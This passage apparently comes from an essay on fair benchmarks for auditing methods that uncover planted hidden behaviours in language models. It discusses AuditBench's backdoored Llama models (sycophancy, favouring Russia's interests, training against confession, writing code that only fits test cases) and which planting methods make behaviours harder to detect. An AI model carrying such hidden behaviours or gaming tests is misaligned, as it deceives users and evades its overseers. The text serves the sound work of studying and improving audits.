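FIND also shows how much a comparison can depend on the inputs each method receives. Some of its functions return a high value for words related to a hidden concept. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on these functions when it chose its own test words, and 0.89 when it had to describe a function from ten supplied words, two of which were related to the concept. The supplied words explain the difference, rather than any disadvantage of experimenting, because GPT-4 also scored 0.89 when it started with the ten words and could then run more tests.

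Giving every method the same inputs is even more important when patterns are rare. A pattern that occurs in 2% of inputs has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. If two methods used separate samples of that size, there would be a 23% chance that the pattern would appear in only one of them. A single occurrence isn't much help either, so the organisers should choose a sample large enough for the rarest and weakest pattern.

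| Goal for a pattern with 2% prevalence | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one occurrence | 149 |
| 95% chance of at least ten occurrences | about 780 |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise in short answers from 20% to 30% | about 8,000 |

The last row assumes a test for association with a threshold of 0.05. A method that edits requests can work with far fewer requests because it can add the pattern to any of them, but it must first include the pattern among its hypotheses.

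*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools under the same limits. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version with one tool at a time. It could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of version and tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool.

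However, the 25,000 tokens did not include the tools' output. The three best tools each had a second model write many prompts, ran the target model on all of them and gave the agent the results. Some of their advantage may therefore come from extra queries. Sheshadri and colleagues offer another explanation, that agents use simpler tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. To separate the two explanations, a fair budget would count every call to the target model and any helper model. Methods that read activations should be ranked both overall and in their own category, so that readers can see what the additional access achieves.

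The organisers also shouldn't hint at what signal to look for. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that no type of explanation led people to clearly reject a faulty model when they didn't know what signal to look for. One type helped when they did know. A method that only confirms a suspicion can still be useful, but it needs a separate test.

### Matching claims by the inputs they cover

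One method may report "names a sum of money" and another "is about billing". To decide whether either describes a planted pattern, the organisers could run each claim's test b(x) on held-out requests and calculate

overlap = inputs that both the claim and the planted pattern cover / inputs that at least one of them covers

FIND is the closest precedent because it compares the code's outputs with those of the true function. Suppose the planted pattern covers 100 of 1,000 held-out requests.

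| Claim | Requests covered | Also in the planted pattern | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a currency sign or "refund" | 80 | 70 | 70/110 = 0.64 |
| Is about billing | 300 | 90 | 90/310 = 0.29 |
| Asks for a refund | 30 | 30 | 30/100 = 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the first claim matches, although a person comparing the wording might have accepted the second. The second claim is too broad and the third too narrow, but their overlaps are almost equal. The organisers should therefore also report how much of each claim lies inside the planted pattern (30% for the second and 100% for the third).

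Two different patterns can cover nearly the same inputs. Suppose the planted pattern is "names a sum of money". If almost all requests that name a sum are brief and few others are, the explanation "is brief" will fit nearly as well. To tell the two apart, organisers need a held-out set with some long requests that name a sum and some brief ones that don't. The set also needs extra examples of rare patterns, since a pattern found in 2% of requests appears only about 20 times in 1,000 ordinary requests. The organisers can then weight the results so that each kind of request counts in proportion to its natural frequency.

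Each planted pattern should match at most one claim. Suppose the models contain 20 planted patterns and a method makes 25 claims, 15 of which match distinct patterns and state the right direction of effect.

- Precision is the share of claims that are correct, 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of planted patterns found, 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75/(0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

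If four of the other ten claims repeat patterns that the method has already found, counting them as correct would raise precision to 19/25 = 0.76 without adding any discoveries. The organisers could merge such claims before scoring, which would leave 21 claims and a precision of 15/21 = 0.71, but they should announce the rule in advance. AuditBench avoids this problem by checking only whether one of ten guesses is right, so it doesn't penalise the other nine.

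Some unmatched claims may also be true. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an agent might report a real problem that nobody planted. The organisers should test unmatched claims by editing new requests. If three of the ten were real, the organisers could report them separately and exclude them from the precision, which would then be 15/22 = 0.68 without merging duplicates.

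Recall also doesn't show which patterns a method misses. A method with a recall of 0.75 could have found all ten common patterns but only five of the ten rare ones, which would matter to an auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

### Baselines and what they rule out

| Baseline | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Local scores, grouped by meaning and averaged | LIME, SHAP or deletion would have found the same patterns with a little extra work |
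| Association counts | The method reports whatever occurs together with an output |
| A language model that reads the same requests and answers | A simpler method would do as well |
| Random patterns of equal prevalence | The matches are due to luck |
| An untrained model | The claims reflect the data or the method's own assumptions |

To test word-level methods fairly, the organisers would group words such as "refund" and "€30" by meaning and average their scores over the requests in which they occur. A language model would then turn the highest-scoring groups into claims.

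*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to count associations. It examines systems that rank images by how well they fit a query. Another model captions the images, and a program counts whether, for example, smiling people are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole dataset. For the query "person", 14 of 15 associations had the same direction in another dataset of people. The associations are therefore fairly stable, but they aren't evidence of a causal effect.

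They also prove that the captions needn't be perfect. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and in a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14 points. The measured difference has the right sign as long as α is greater than β. But the formula assumes the same error rates in both sets of images. If the captioner noticed smiles more often in close-ups, and the system ranked close-ups highly, the counts could show a difference where none exists. The same applies when a language model decides whether a request contains a pattern.

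The organisers could make association counts a demanding test by adding decoys. For example, they could choose requests so that most of the ones that mention a sum of money also begin with a greeting. Greetings would then be correlated with short answers without affecting them, and a method that reports greetings as a cause would lose points.

The language model baseline should receive the same requests and answers as every other method, because this kind of baseline has been competitive in model diffing.

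Random patterns show how much overlap to expect by chance. If a planted pattern and an unrelated claim each cover a share p of the inputs, their expected overlap is about p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p). This is 0.05 when p is 10%, 0.25 when p is 40% and 0.67 when p is 80%. A claim about a very common pattern could therefore pass the threshold of 0.5 by luck, so the organisers should avoid such patterns or raise the threshold for them.

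The nearest precedent for the untrained model is also in the 2020 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced some of a trained network's weights with random ones. One class of attribution methods gave results that didn't depend on the weights in the network's higher layers, so they could not explain what those layers had learned. An untrained language model writes gibberish, so the twins are a better check for claims about answers. The untrained model is more useful for claims about internal components. If a method finds equally convincing attention patterns in a model with random weights, training did not produce them.

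### Natural patterns as a second track

A fair objection to planted patterns is that they are simpler than natural ones. Bastings and colleagues, for example, used tokens that appeared nowhere else in the data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from interpretability tools on natural behaviour, which supports this concern.

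Results also depend on how the patterns are planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents about the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. It was 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger kind, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat on this harder group. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with natural faults. Planting patterns in several ways reduces the risk of rewarding methods that work for only one way of planting, but it doesn't show that planted patterns resemble natural ones.

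A second track would use a model with no planted patterns. The organisers would collect a fixed number of claims from each method, all in the same format. They would test every claim by editing the pattern out of new requests and comparing the effect with that of a paraphrase that keeps the pattern. The people who prepare the edits should not know which method produced each claim.

This track can measure precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many natural patterns exist. The organisers could instead report each method's share of all patterns that any method found. Suppose method A has 12 confirmed patterns and method B has nine, with six in common. Together they found 15, so their shares are 0.80 and 0.60. If the two methods found patterns independently, the organisers could estimate the total as 12 × 9/6 = 18. But both methods are likely to find the easiest patterns, which increases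 the number in common and makes this estimate too low.

Researchers still need the planted track, because they can identify a pattern that every method missed only if they already know it is there. If the two tracks rank the methods similarly, researchers can use the planted track for routine comparisons, since it takes fewer resources. If the rankings differ, the natural track is the better guide for explaining ordinary models.

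### Separate scores for separate abilities

A single total score would mix three abilities: discovery, description and causal accuracy. Discovery is finding the right inputs, which precision and recall measure using b(x). To measure description, the organisers could give a person or a language model only the sentence from each claim and check whether they can pick out the requests that have the pattern. Causal accuracy is predicting the pattern effect, which the organisers could measure as the share of matched claims whose predicted effect is within a third of the measured one.

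| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (F1) | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Description | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Causal accuracy | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These invented methods have the same average score but suit different purposes. An auditor looking for leads would choose A, while a developer deciding whether a pattern is worth fixing would choose B. Any other weighting would rank one method higher without making it better at both jobs.

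AuditBench provides examples of methods that succeed at one stage and fail at the next. One of its models becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. A tool's summaries described this directly, but agents that read them mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, sparse autoencoder features pointed to programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed that the model was writing solutions that only fit the test cases. A total score would record both cases as failures, even though the tools had found relevant evidence and the agents failed to use it.
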